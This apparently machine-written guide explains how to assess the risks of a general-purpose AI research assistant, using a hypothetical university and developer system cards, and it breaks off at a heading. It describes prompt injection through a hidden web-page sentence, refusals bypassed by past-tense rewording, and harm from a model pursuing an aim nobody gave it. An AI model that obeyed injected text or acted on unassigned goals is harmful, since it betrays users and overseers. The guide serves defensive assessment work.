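# How to assess the risks of a general-purpose AI research assistant

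## What an AI research assistant is and what a risk assessment does

An AI research assistant is software that connects a general AI model to tools such as web search, file reading and code execution, and uses them to carry out research tasks in many steps. Users can ask about almost any subject and get a written report, usually with references and sometimes with the code used to calculate its figures. A risk assessment of the assistant is an organised attempt to work out what harm could result from using it, how likely and severe that harm would be, and what to do about it. Risk assessment is much older than AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compares versions of it from nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations.

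### From a question to a report

A doctor on a panel that writes treatment guidelines for other doctors might ask the assistant whether regular walking lowers blood pressure in people over seventy. The model first writes a plan to find trials and earlier reviews and compare their results. Software around the model then turns parts of that text into actions. For example, it turns a proposed search into a query to a search engine. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), which describes tests of a research assistant made by the chip company NVIDIA, calls this software the orchestrator.

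The search results come back to the model as more text. It picks papers to open, reads them, and may write a short program to pool the figures from a dozen trials. The system runs the program and returns the output. If the program crashes or two trials disagree, the model revises its plan and tries again before eventually writing the report. Nobody fixes the number or order of these steps beforehand. Each step builds on text from the steps before it, so an early mistake can end up in the final report.

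Suppose the report on walking cites a trial that nobody ever ran. This happens because a language model writes references as it writes everything else, by generating plausible text, so a reference can be false if nothing checks it against a real paper. Researchers call such output a hallucination. Ghosh and colleagues use a similar case, a medical research report with made-up numbers, as an example of a fault that harms users without any attacker.

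The capabilities of the best systems change month by month. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents (systems that act through tools) could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that pace, the figure was out of date by the autumn. Researchers were already using general-purpose AI for literature reviews, data analysis and experimental design, according to a summary of the same report on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. By July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had described models that beat PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and new cyber capabilities that had raised the number of vulnerabilities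 found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Performance is still uneven. The February report lists recovery from basic errors in long workflows among the weak points, which matters for a system that works in long chains of steps.

### The model, the system and the specialised tool

In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, using GPT-5 and ChatGPT as their example. The model is the program that turns inputs into outputs. The system is the finished product, which adds a chat interface, web access, content filters and connections to other applications.

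The distinction matters because the same model can be part of two systems with very different risks. In a bare chat window, it can give the doctor a false reference. With web search and access to the hospital's shared files, it can also send a confidential file somewhere it should not go. Ghosh and colleagues therefore argue that safety is a property of the whole system of models, tools, data and orchestrator, and that an assessor has to test a model again inside the workflow where people will use it. A developer's tests of the model alone are useful evidence, but they are not enough for a hospital that has connected the model to its own files.

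The uses of a specialised scientific tool are easier to predict. A protein-design model works only on proteins, so an expert can list its uses fairly completely. The line between specialised and general-purpose AI is not sharp, though. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt such models to several tasks, including the design of small proteins. But people don't use it for unrelated work such as summarising a tax treaty. An operator (the organisation that runs the assistant and sets its permissions) may also let a general assistant call a specialised tool, and the assessor must then include that tool when listing what the assistant can access.

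### The basic terms

A *capability* is what the assistant can do, and how well, when it tries. *Access* means the data, tools, accounts and networks that the operator permits it to read, use or change. Writing convincing references is a capability, and permission to save text straight into the panel's draft is access. A *hazard* is any capability, permission or condition that could lead to harm. Either of these examples may be a hazard, and so is a panel too busy to look up references.

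The *harm* in the example is the stroke suffered by a patient who gave up her tablets for a walking programme because a guideline relied on an imaginary trial. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft product standards, limits harm to damage to people's health, property or the environment. That is too narrow for a research assistant, because a leaked file or a ruined reputation should also count.

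A *path* is the ordered series of steps from a hazard to a harm. The model generates the reference, the doctor copies it into the draft, the reviewers do not look it up, the panel publishes, another doctor follows the advice, and the patient stops her tablets. If any of these steps does not happen, this path does not lead to harm. Touzet and colleagues insist that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks themselves, and the path shows why. A test might find that a model invents 2% of its references, but we cannot work out from that number alone how many patients come to harm, because every step after the first depends on people.

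*Risk* is the likelihood of a given harm combined with its severity. ISO/IEC define it in nearly those words, as does *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The definition needs both parts because a false reference in a footnote on the history of blood pressure may be just as likely as one behind a treatment recommendation, but it would do far less harm.

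Suppose a false reference changes a recommendation in one of every 200 guidelines that panels publish when working by hand, and in five of every 200 when they use the assistant. The *baseline*, the risk without the assistant, is one in 200, and the added risk is four in 200. A *safeguard* is any measure that makes a path less likely or its harm smaller, such as a program that looks up every reference in a library catalogue and flags those it cannot find. If the program reduces the five to two, the *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is two in 200. Whether that is acceptable depends on the *acceptance limit*, the level of risk above which the operator will not release the system as it stands. The operator has to set this limit before anyone knows the results, or it will be tempted to set it to match them.

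Human baselines for an AI research assistant are hard to find. NIST points out that AI systems perform tasks differently from people, which complicates any comparison. For example, a tired doctor may misremember what a real paper found, while an AI assistant may cite a paper that doesn't exist. Reviewers who are used to the doctor's kind of mistake may not think to check whether the paper exists.

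When a person wants to do harm, the comparison with the baseline is called *uplift*, which is how much better they do a task with the assistant than with the means they would otherwise have, such as a search engine and a library. The assessor records all of this in a *risk register*, a table that lists each identified risk with its cause, score, safeguard and the person responsible.

The word "safe" is better left out of the register. ISO/IEC advise against using it to describe products, because the public tends to take it as a promise that nothing can go wrong, when some risk always remains.

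### The usual sequence of steps

The order of the steps comes from general risk management, mainly from ISO 31000, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2009. The current edition, *Risk management* (2018), applies to any organisation and any type of risk. It offers only guidance, and ISO does not allow its use for certification. ISO confirmed the edition in 2023 and now lists it as due for revision. The steps apply to the guideline panel as follows.

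1. Scope. The assessor settles which version of the assistant, which users and which tasks to examine, and the criteria for judging the results.
2. Identify. The assessor looks for hazards and traces the paths that lead from them to harm. The false reference turns up here, one hopes.
3. Analyse. How often does the model invent a reference, how often do reviewers miss it, and what happens to patients when they do?
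4. Evaluate. The operator compares the estimated risk with the acceptance limit.
5. Treat. The operator adds a safeguard, takes away a permission or drops the use altogether, and the assessor estimates the risk again.
6. Review. Somebody watches the system in use and reopens the assessment when something changes.

ISO uses the term "risk assessment" only for identification, analysis and evaluation, and treats the other steps as part of the wider risk management process. People who work on AI often use the term for the whole sequence. This wider sense is more practical here because an estimate protects people only if it leads to a decision.

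A larger difference concerns the meaning of risk. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. This definition suits a company planning its year, but Touzet and colleagues find it less relevant to advanced AI because it centres on the organisation, while the harm may fall on people outside it. For example, the health of the patient with the stroke is not among the objectives of the company that built the assistant. The ISO/IEC definition, which is based on the probability and severity of harm, is therefore the better one to use with ISO 31000's sequence.

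NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the same work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping roughly covers setting the scope and looking for hazards, measuring covers analysis, managing covers treatment, and governing covers who is responsible for the work. NIST adds that the actions under these headings are not a checklist and do not necessarily follow a set order. It is now revising the framework. Versions made for AI developers, such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, build on the same ideas.

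### Why a general assistant strains the method

ISO/IEC's procedure begins with a list of the likely users, the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse. A competent person can write that list for a hedge trimmer in an afternoon, but it is harder to write for a research assistant, because its intended use, research, rules out very little. NIST observes that developers often do not know how people will use their systems, and Bengio and colleagues conclude in the safety report that testing before release cannot anticipate every way of failing. They give the example of researchers who got past some models' refusals by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Nobody can list all the questions users will ask, but an assessor can partly make up for this by starting from the assistant's permissions, which the operator granted and can list.

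Behaviour also varies between runs. When asked the same question twice, the assistant may consult different papers and give a false reference only one of those times. Ghosh and colleagues say that prediction and testing are fundamentally harder than for traditional software, and warn that failures can be difficult to reproduce. Small tests can easily miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one run out of 100, and the runs are independent, 50 runs will all be free of it about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). An assessor needs about 300 runs of a single question for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

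Developers keep changing a system after release by training it further and connecting it to new sources of information. If an operator rents the model over the internet, the assistant may change without any action by the operator, and last month's estimate of how often it invents references may no longer be accurate. ISO 31000 provides for monitoring and review, but a yearly review, which may be enough for a machine that stays as the factory made it, is far too infrequent for an assistant that can change overnight.

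### Three kinds of path

It helps to sort paths by who causes the harm. In a *misuse path*, someone intends harm, or at least a fraud that leads to it. That person may be the user, such as a man who sells a walking programme, has the assistant fabricate supporting trials, and submits them to the panel as evidence. It may also be an outsider who never opens the assistant. He hides a sentence in a web page telling any AI system that reads the page to cite his product, and the assistant follows it as if the doctor had typed it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. In a *failure path*, no person intends harm or fraud, as with the doctor and her imaginary trial. This category includes harm from a model that pursues an aim no person gave it.

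The sorting affects both the estimates and the safeguards. With a malicious user, the estimate depends heavily on how many such people there are and how much uplift they get, and refusing the request may help. Refusing the doctor's request does not help against the hidden sentence, because her question was proper, so the defence has to deal with what the assistant reads. For a failure path, the assessor can run ordinary questions and count the errors, because no adversary changes tactics in response.

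Some harms fit none of this neatly. Bengio and colleagues distinguish *systemic risks*, which come from the widespread use of AI across a society, and a hospital assessing one assistant will see little of those. Within one system, the more likely mistake is to look only for deliberate harm. Touzet and colleagues note that threat modelling, a common way of finding risks in AI systems, usually assumes an adversary who means to cause harm. An assessor who used only threat modelling could miss unintended problems such as the imaginary trial.

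## Setting the scope of the assessment

Two careful people can assess the same assistant and disagree because one tested it with email access and the other without. To prevent this, the assessor writes down the scope before looking for hazards. The scope consists of seven choices: the decision that the assessment will inform, the exact version and configuration, the intended and excluded uses, the user groups, the harms that count, the baseline, and the acceptance limit.

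A hypothetical university wants to give an AI research assistant to all of its 2,000 researchers. It expects them to assign it 40,000 tasks a year, or about 20 each. The assistant can search the web, read the files that researchers upload (including unpublished manuscripts), run Python code without network access, and use email. The university rents the model from a developer but decides which tools to connect. It worries most that a manuscript will leak before publication.

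Developers face the same seven choices and make them differently. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a system card (a report on the tests it ran and the safeguards it added) with each major release. Two of these cards are about research assistants. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published in February, covers a tool that searches the web, reads uploaded files and runs Python, so it resembles the university's assistant but has no email access. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July, covers a product that can also operate a web browser, use a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) and read the user's connected accounts, such as Google Drive.

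### The decision and the version

The university is deciding whether to switch on an existing product, whereas a developer decides whether to release one, to whom and with which safeguards. The university could ask for a yes or no, which takes little work because the assessor tests only one configuration. But a university that has already signed the contract will find it hard to accept a no. It could instead ask which tools to allow, so that it can refuse email and keep the rest. This takes more work, since each combination of tools needs its own estimate. As a compromise, the university asks whether to release the assistant with all four tools and, if not, which tool to withdraw first.

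The same product name can refer to different versions of a model. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of two GPT-5.6 models while the July versions remained in use in some of its products. The reasoning setting controls how much work the model does before it answers, and OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest setting available because most use happens there. Those tests therefore did not cover use by a researcher who turns the setting up to get a better literature review.

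A product can even change during a test. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, was examining ChatGPT agent before its release when the agent apparently stopped carrying out long chains of searches and calculations and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on the questions SecureBio was using at the time fell below those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

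Safeguards are part of the configuration too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one model that differed only in their safeguards. One early variant, which ran without the usual filters for biological content, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused them from the start. A test with the filters on is closer to what users will encounter, so the university needs that result for its estimate. It should also ask the developer for results without the filters, which show what protection remains if somebody gets past them.

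The university also has to decide whether to stay on one version of the model, if the developer allows it, or always take the newest. Staying on one version keeps its estimates valid for longer, but the university may miss security improvements. If it always takes the newest version, it has to repeat some tests after each update. In either case, the scope should list the model version, reasoning setting, tools, filters and date.

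### Uses and users

The university defines the intended use as literature reviews, data analysis, comments on drafts and routine correspondence. It excludes hiring decisions and advice to patients. A short list of tasks makes testing easier, but researchers will stray from it, so the assessor has to allow for other uses.

An excluded use should stay in the assessment as foreseeable misuse, because training a model to refuse it may not be enough on its own to prevent it. OpenAI ruled out using ChatGPT agent to gather private personal data, gamble or transfer money between accounts, and trained the model to refuse such requests. In tests, the model refused 98.5% of the tasks that invaded someone's privacy, 97% of disallowed financial tasks such as gambling, and 89% of high-stakes ones such as transfers.

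Exclusions can also block legitimate work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on its GPT-6.2 models and acknowledged that this limits some legitimate research into software vulnerabilities. The university's computer security group would notice these restrictions, though a historian would not.

The choice of user groups can greatly change the estimate. A developer that sells to the public must assume that some customers mean harm. A developer can also limit a product to people it has vetted, as OpenAI did in November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers received it at first. Vetting reduces the number of malicious users and justifies looser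 restrictions, but it takes time, and attackers can still steal vetted accounts.

The university knows its users by name and employs most of them, so it can expect fewer malicious users than the developer can, but its users upload more valuable files. Treating all 2,000 users as one group is simpler than separating those whose manuscripts have commercial value. The university keeps one group for the release decision and notes that a few laboratories hold most of the patentable work. The assessment also covers the administrators who run the system and people who never log in, such as anyone who can email a researcher.

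### The harms that count

In the February card, OpenAI listed six specific risk areas for deep research: prompt injection, disallowed content, privacy, the ability to run code, bias and hallucination. In July it listed only three for ChatGPT agent: prompt injection, the agent's own mistakes, and users who ask for something harmful. OpenAI still tested the agent for bias and hallucination in its standard evaluations, and its tests of harmful requests covered whether the agent refused to invade people's privacy, so the shorter list does not mean that the product was safer. An assessor who compares two lists has to check whether a harm missing from one was tested under another heading.

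OpenAI separately assesses severe harms to the public, including help with biological weapons and cyber attacks. The university cannot repeat that work, because it has neither the specialists nor a version of the model without safeguards. It can rely on OpenAI's results for those harms, provided it checks that its own tools do not change the results. But no developer will estimate how often manuscripts leak from this university, so the university has to do that itself.

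The university's assessment includes harm to outsiders as well as harms the university would have to pay for. Counting only the latter would make the list short and easy to defend to the finance office, but it would leave out harm to a volunteer whose medical details appear in a draft. The list covers leaked manuscripts, exposed personal data, false findings in published work and deliberate misuse. The university calls a leak serious if somebody outside it obtains enough of an unpublished manuscript to be useful to a rival, without the authors' consent.

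### Marginal and absolute risk

*Marginal risk*, or added risk, is the difference between the risk with the assistant in use and the baseline. *Absolute risk* is the total risk with the assistant in use, regardless of the baseline.

The argument for assessing marginal risk is that the decision to adopt an assistant can only change the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it. Suppose the university's researchers already paste manuscripts into chatbots on their personal accounts, and this causes one serious leak every ten years, or 0.1 a year. An assistant expected to cause 0.03 serious leaks a year would reduce the total by 0.07 a year if it fully replaced the chatbots. A university that considered only the assistant's own risk might reject it and keep the greater risk from the chatbots.

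That argument depends on the baseline, though, and an assessor can choose one that makes almost any product look good. The same assistant looks much worse when compared with a library and a search engine. Some researchers will also keep using their personal chatbots after the university buys the assistant, so its risks will add to the existing ones. And the university could reduce the existing leaks in other ways, such as training its staff.

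A baseline that moves with each release causes a different problem. If every version adds a fifth of the acceptable risk, no version looks alarming compared with the last, but the sixth exceeds the limit. OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent, writing that each recent gain in biological capability might appear minor in isolation, but that such gains together could take a model over its threshold.

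The university therefore uses both marginal and absolute risk. It fixes its baseline as the researchers' practice in the month before the first trial, including their use of personal chatbots. It uses the marginal risk to choose between the assistant and other options. It applies the acceptance limit to the absolute risk of leaks through the assistant, so that a series of small upgrades cannot raise the risk to the limit unnoticed.

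### The acceptance limit

The university sets the limit at one serious leak of a manuscript in 50 years, or 0.02 a year. No assistant that reads manuscripts and sends email could meet a limit of zero, though zero would sound more responsible. The limit is a number because committee members could each interpret a phrase such as "very unlikely" differently, even though they would agree on the phrase more easily. The university must judge how much harm it will accept in return for the assistant's benefits, so the limit cannot be determined by testing.

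A limit of one leak in 50 years is an average rate, so a leak could happen much sooner. If leaks occur independently at a steady rate of 0.02 a year, the chance of at least one in the first ten years is about 18%.

Dividing the limit by the number of tasks makes it easier to see how strict it is:

0.02 leaks a year ÷ 40,000 tasks a year = 0.0000005 leaks per task

That is one leak in every two million tasks. If the researchers use the assistant twice as much as expected, the leak rate per task must halve to stay within the limit.

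Ordinary testing cannot confirm such a low rate. To be 95% confident of it from trials alone, the assessor would need about six million tasks without a serious leak, which is 150 years of use at this university. The assessor has to estimate the rate from the separate steps that lead to a leak, each of which happens often enough in tests to measure.

OpenAI instead bases its main thresholds on what a model can do, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. A developer can test for a capability before release, when there is no record of harm to count. But a rating of High does not measure how often anything will go wrong, so the university cannot compare it with 0.02 a year.

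### What the tools changed in OpenAI's ratings

In February 2025 OpenAI rated deep research Medium in all four categories of severe risk it assessed: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. The higher rating does not by itself show that the browser, terminal and connected accounts made a research assistant far more dangerous, because the model and the basis of the ratings had also changed.

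The February card gives the clearest evidence of a single tool's effect, because OpenAI tested the same model with and without web browsing. The tests were practice hacking problems in which the model has to find hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable system. With 12 attempts at each problem, the model solved 55% of the college-level problems without browsing and 91% with it.

Most of that gain came from looking up the answers. In many runs the model had found hints or whole solutions online. When OpenAI removed those runs, the single-attempt success rate with browsing fell from 56.8% to 39%, and the difference between the results with and without browsing was within the margin of error. A new target would have no published solution, so the original scores overstate how much browsing would help an attacker. In biology, browsing added about four percentage points on a set of unpublished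 questions about practical laboratory knowledge.

By July the ability to gather sources mattered more. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent performed at roughly the level of o3 except on tasks that depend on finding and combining many sources, where it did better. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions of this kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. The test was small, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which biases the comparison against o3. The agent was also a newer model, so its tools may not explain all of the improvement.

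The tools made a clearer difference to the user's risks. OpenAI had prevented deep research from constructing its own web addresses, since an address can carry stolen data, and had kept its Python tool off the internet. ChatGPT agent could work inside a user's email account and read connected files, and it could also buy the wrong product or type private details into an online form. OpenAI added safeguards, including requests for the user's confirmation. The High rating concerns severe biological harm and is not based on these risks, but they matter more than the rating to a university worried about its manuscripts.

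The newer model seems to explain little of the change. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 in cybersecurity and no better on tasks relevant to AI research. It also scored no higher than earlier models on a set of virology questions.

Precaution was a bigger reason for the High rating. OpenAI defines High as being able to help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it said it did not have definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It chose the rating because the agent was slightly more capable than its earlier models, which it had reported in February were already close to the threshold.

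The two ratings also use different scales. In February, the Medium rating took safeguards into account, and OpenAI could release only models rated Medium or below. The High rating in July described the capability itself, and OpenAI released the agent with safeguards meant to reduce the resulting risk. Most of the apparent jump from Medium to High therefore seems to come from precaution and the change of scale, and a smaller part from better use of sources.

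The ratings have risen since. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, as it had ChatGPT agent. According to its card for the GPT-5.6 models, it treated them as High in cybersecurity too. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became its first model to reach the top rating, Critical, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", so even this rating of a model depends on assumptions about the system around it.

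In November OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra, the larger model, is the first it has released outside the company to reach High in AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. If the university's supplier moves from a 2025 model to one of these, the university should not carry over the old ratings, even if its own tools stay the same.

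### How scoping goes wrong

Tests of a model cover only part of the system that uses it, though an assessor who is short of time may treat the developer's model tests as tests of the whole system. In one set of tests, ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch sensitive data and pass it on. OpenAI noted that this figure covers only the model's behaviour, not the product's other defences. The figure does not measure how often ChatGPT agent leaks data, let alone how often the university's assistant does. Developers also have to check whether their assessment of a model covers the systems they build with it. When OpenAI (2026) built GPT-6 Astra into a new line of always-on agents, it added an appendix about them to the model's system card, less than four weeks after publishing the card.

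Internal use is also easy to leave out. Staff often have access to a system before anyone else does, sometimes with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and external release as separate stages, each with its own protections, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on internal use. Infobae reports that before OpenAI widened its own use of GPT-6.2 Astra, it built a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

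At the university, the computing staff might try the assistant on real manuscripts for six weeks before the launch. A leak during the trial would harm the authors as much as one after launch. The scope should therefore include all use from the first real manuscript onwards, and tasks from the trial should count towards the 40,000.

The committee can also make the mistake of setting the acceptance limit after it sees the results. If the estimate is 0.04 leaks a year, somebody will point out that this is only one leak in 25 years, which will sound reasonable to people who have already paid for the licences. If the committee had set a limit of 0.02 beforehand, it would know that the risk was twice what it had agreed to accept, and it would have to add a safeguard or withdraw a tool.

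OpenAI points out that it first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached their current levels. Publishing early makes it harder to move a threshold quietly, but it did not settle what would happen once a model crossed one. A customer who took the February 2025 rule of "Medium or below" as permanent would have been surprised by the release of a Critical model in September 2026. The two rules may differ less than their labels do, because the February scores already took safeguards into account and the later ratings do not. Still, the university should write down both the limit and what it will do if the assistant exceeds it. The committee may change either later, but only for a reason it would have accepted before it saw the estimate.

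## Listing what the assistant can do and measuring how well

Once the scope is written, the assessor lists the capabilities that could contribute to a harm and measures each one. A general assistant can do too many things to list in full, so it is quicker to start from the harms in the scope and work back to the skills they would require. For a research assistant, most of those skills fall into five groups.

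| Capability | A harmful task it could serve | A possible measure | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and combining knowledge | Naming an anonymous volunteer from scattered details | Share of invented volunteers named correctly | Research students with the same sources |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Rescuing dangerous laboratory work that has failed | Score on expert-written questions about failed experiments | Specialists answering in their own field |
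| Writing and running code | Breaking into a computer system | Share of practice systems breached | Security staff at several levels of experience |
| Planning long tasks | Carrying out an attack of many steps unsupervised | Length of task completed at a stated success rate | The time a skilled person needs |
| Persuading people | Talking a colleague into sending an unpublished manuscript | Share of readers who agree after one message | Messages written by people |

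The groups overlap. Breaking into a company's network, for example, takes both coding and long-term planning, and the assessor can list it under either as long as somebody measures it. Persuasion is hard to measure because only human readers can show how persuasive a text is, and volunteers who know they are in an experiment may be warier or more obliging than a colleague reading email at the end of a workday. A university that cannot run a study with human readers should list persuasion as unmeasured.

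### From a harmful task to a recorded range

The university's list of harms includes exposed personal data, so its assessor might begin by testing whether the assistant can name an anonymous volunteer from the details in a draft manuscript. The assessor invents 50 volunteers, writes a draft that describes them without names, and spreads clues to each volunteer's identity across mock web pages. The assessor then measures the share of volunteers the assistant names correctly. Because the volunteers are invented, the test does not expose anyone's personal data, and the answers cannot have been in the model's training data.

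In the first run, the assistant has its default settings and one attempt per volunteer. It names nine of the 50 and refuses to try for another 15. Someone who badly wanted the names would keep trying, so the assessor should also try to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call *elicitation*. The assessor turns up the reasoning setting, allows three attempts, and words the request as a check on whether the draft protects its volunteers. The assistant now names 21 and refuses two. Research students with the same pages and an hour per volunteer name 12 on average.

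The assessor records a range of 18% to 42% for the assistant and 24% for the students, along with the settings used to get each figure. From the first run alone, the assessor would have concluded that the assistant was worse at this than a student.

Counting only the best of a model's several attempts can overstate how much it would help a novice. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On a biological design task scored by a jury of other models, Beam averaged 27.9% over all its attempts, but its best attempt out of three averaged 51.6%. The higher figure applies to a user who can recognise the best attempt. Novices often can't, though almost anyone can when the output is code that either runs or crashes.

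Refusals can hide a capability completely. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version of the model intended for launch refused to attempt a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. A variant with neither filters nor trained refusals got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on that task. A tester with only the launch version would have learned nothing about how well the model could do the task. The university therefore asks the developer for results from tests run without safeguards.

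Some faults are simple formatting errors. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer instructions, which caused the scoring program to treat clear answers as missing. Without a correction, those models would have looked less capable than they are.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Published instructions for an experiment rarely explain what to do when it fails, so troubleshooting is a large part of practical skill. OpenAI suspects that learning such skills is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to create a known biological threat. SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a widely used measure of troubleshooting ability.

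Virologists who had PhDs, or were close to finishing them, wrote the original VCT's 322 questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a detailed laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements about it. The topics include growing cells and isolating viruses. SecureBio chose methods that have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left out openly hazardous material. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the photographs and microscope images are original, and the dataset is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The answers should therefore be less likely than those of a public test to appear in a model's training data.

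A response earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. On a question with seven statements, someone who has an independent 80% chance of judging each one correctly gets the whole question right about 21% of the time (0.8 to the power of 7). At 92% per statement, that rises to 56%. A modest advantage on single statements therefore becomes a large gap in the final score, so a model's score of 56% against an expert's 22% does not mean the model has two and a half times the expert's knowledge of virology.

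SecureBio recruited 36 virologists, who scored 22.1% on average. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in science, reports that they answered questions in their own sub-specialties with access to the internet. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), experts setting baselines on tests of this format have 15 to 30 minutes per question and can use any resource except AI language models and colleagues. Virologists at work can consult colleagues and take longer over a problem, so the comparison probably overstates how well the models perform relative to experts.

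Even so, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, better than 94% of the virologists. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat all the virologists. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% in June. In September OpenAI reported 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra, or 63.11% if every refusal counts as a correct answer.

Those two figures for Astra come from the same run. The lower one counts refusals as wrong answers, while the higher one, which OpenAI considers a conservative upper bound, counts them as correct. On the VCT, both figures fall on the same side of OpenAI's 31% threshold, which is its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. On another of OpenAI's tests, 60 questions about practical knowledge that people in the field seldom write down, Astra scored 63.33% or 90.00%. Whether it exceeded the 80% threshold on that test therefore depends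 on how refusals are scored, and an assessor who recorded only one of the scores would hide this.

Open-weight models are close behind, if they are behind at all. In July 2026 SecureBio released a second version of the VCT with 279 questions, and Reflection AI ran 13 open models on the 107 that need no image. Experts had scored 21.1% on those 107 questions, while Beam scored 52% and GLM-5.2, the best of the 13, scored 56.4%. These scores can't be compared directly with Astra's because the questions differ.

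Scores for the same test can differ between sources too. In spring 2026, the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models, when SecureBio had recorded no score above 52.0%. SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of results from running every model in the same configuration, which makes it a better source for comparing two models than separate press releases.

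The VCT does not test whether a model will help a malicious user, or whether anyone could carry out its advice in a laboratory. Troubleshooting is also only one of several abilities, and a model can be better at some kinds of troubleshooting than others. Astra scored 41.36% on 108 open-ended questions about faults in published laboratory methods, below OpenAI's expert threshold of 54%.

### Long tasks in cybersecurity

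For long tasks, researchers often use a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured as the time a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is different from the time the model spends running. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

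The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. This task length is the model's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The estimate holds only for tasks similar to those in AISI's narrow set, and for a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) per task.

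Newer models handle much longer tasks. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, went well beyond both trends. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI as saying it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun.

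If a university reviews its assistant once a year, a starting figure of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes by the next review if it doubled every eight months, and to 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. AISI warns that its curve is neither a forecast nor a fixed law. The university should therefore use the trend to decide how often to retest, and base its estimates on the test results.

AISI also tests models on complete simulated attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level practice problems. No model could solve problems at that level before April 2025. AISI then gave it a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. The attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten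 attempts.

Three successes in only ten attempts leave the true success rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. Average progress is more informative. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. A model that usually fails to finish could still greatly help a person who can do the remaining ten steps.

A fixed token budget makes models from different years comparable, but AISI acknowledges that its budget understates what the best models can do. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* describes an AISI study in which larger computing budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent, with especially large gains in cybersecurity and software development. Tasks that take people longer also took the models more tokens, so a low budget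 understates ability most on the long tasks that worry assessors, and an attacker with money can buy more tokens than the test allowed.

### One model with three time horizons

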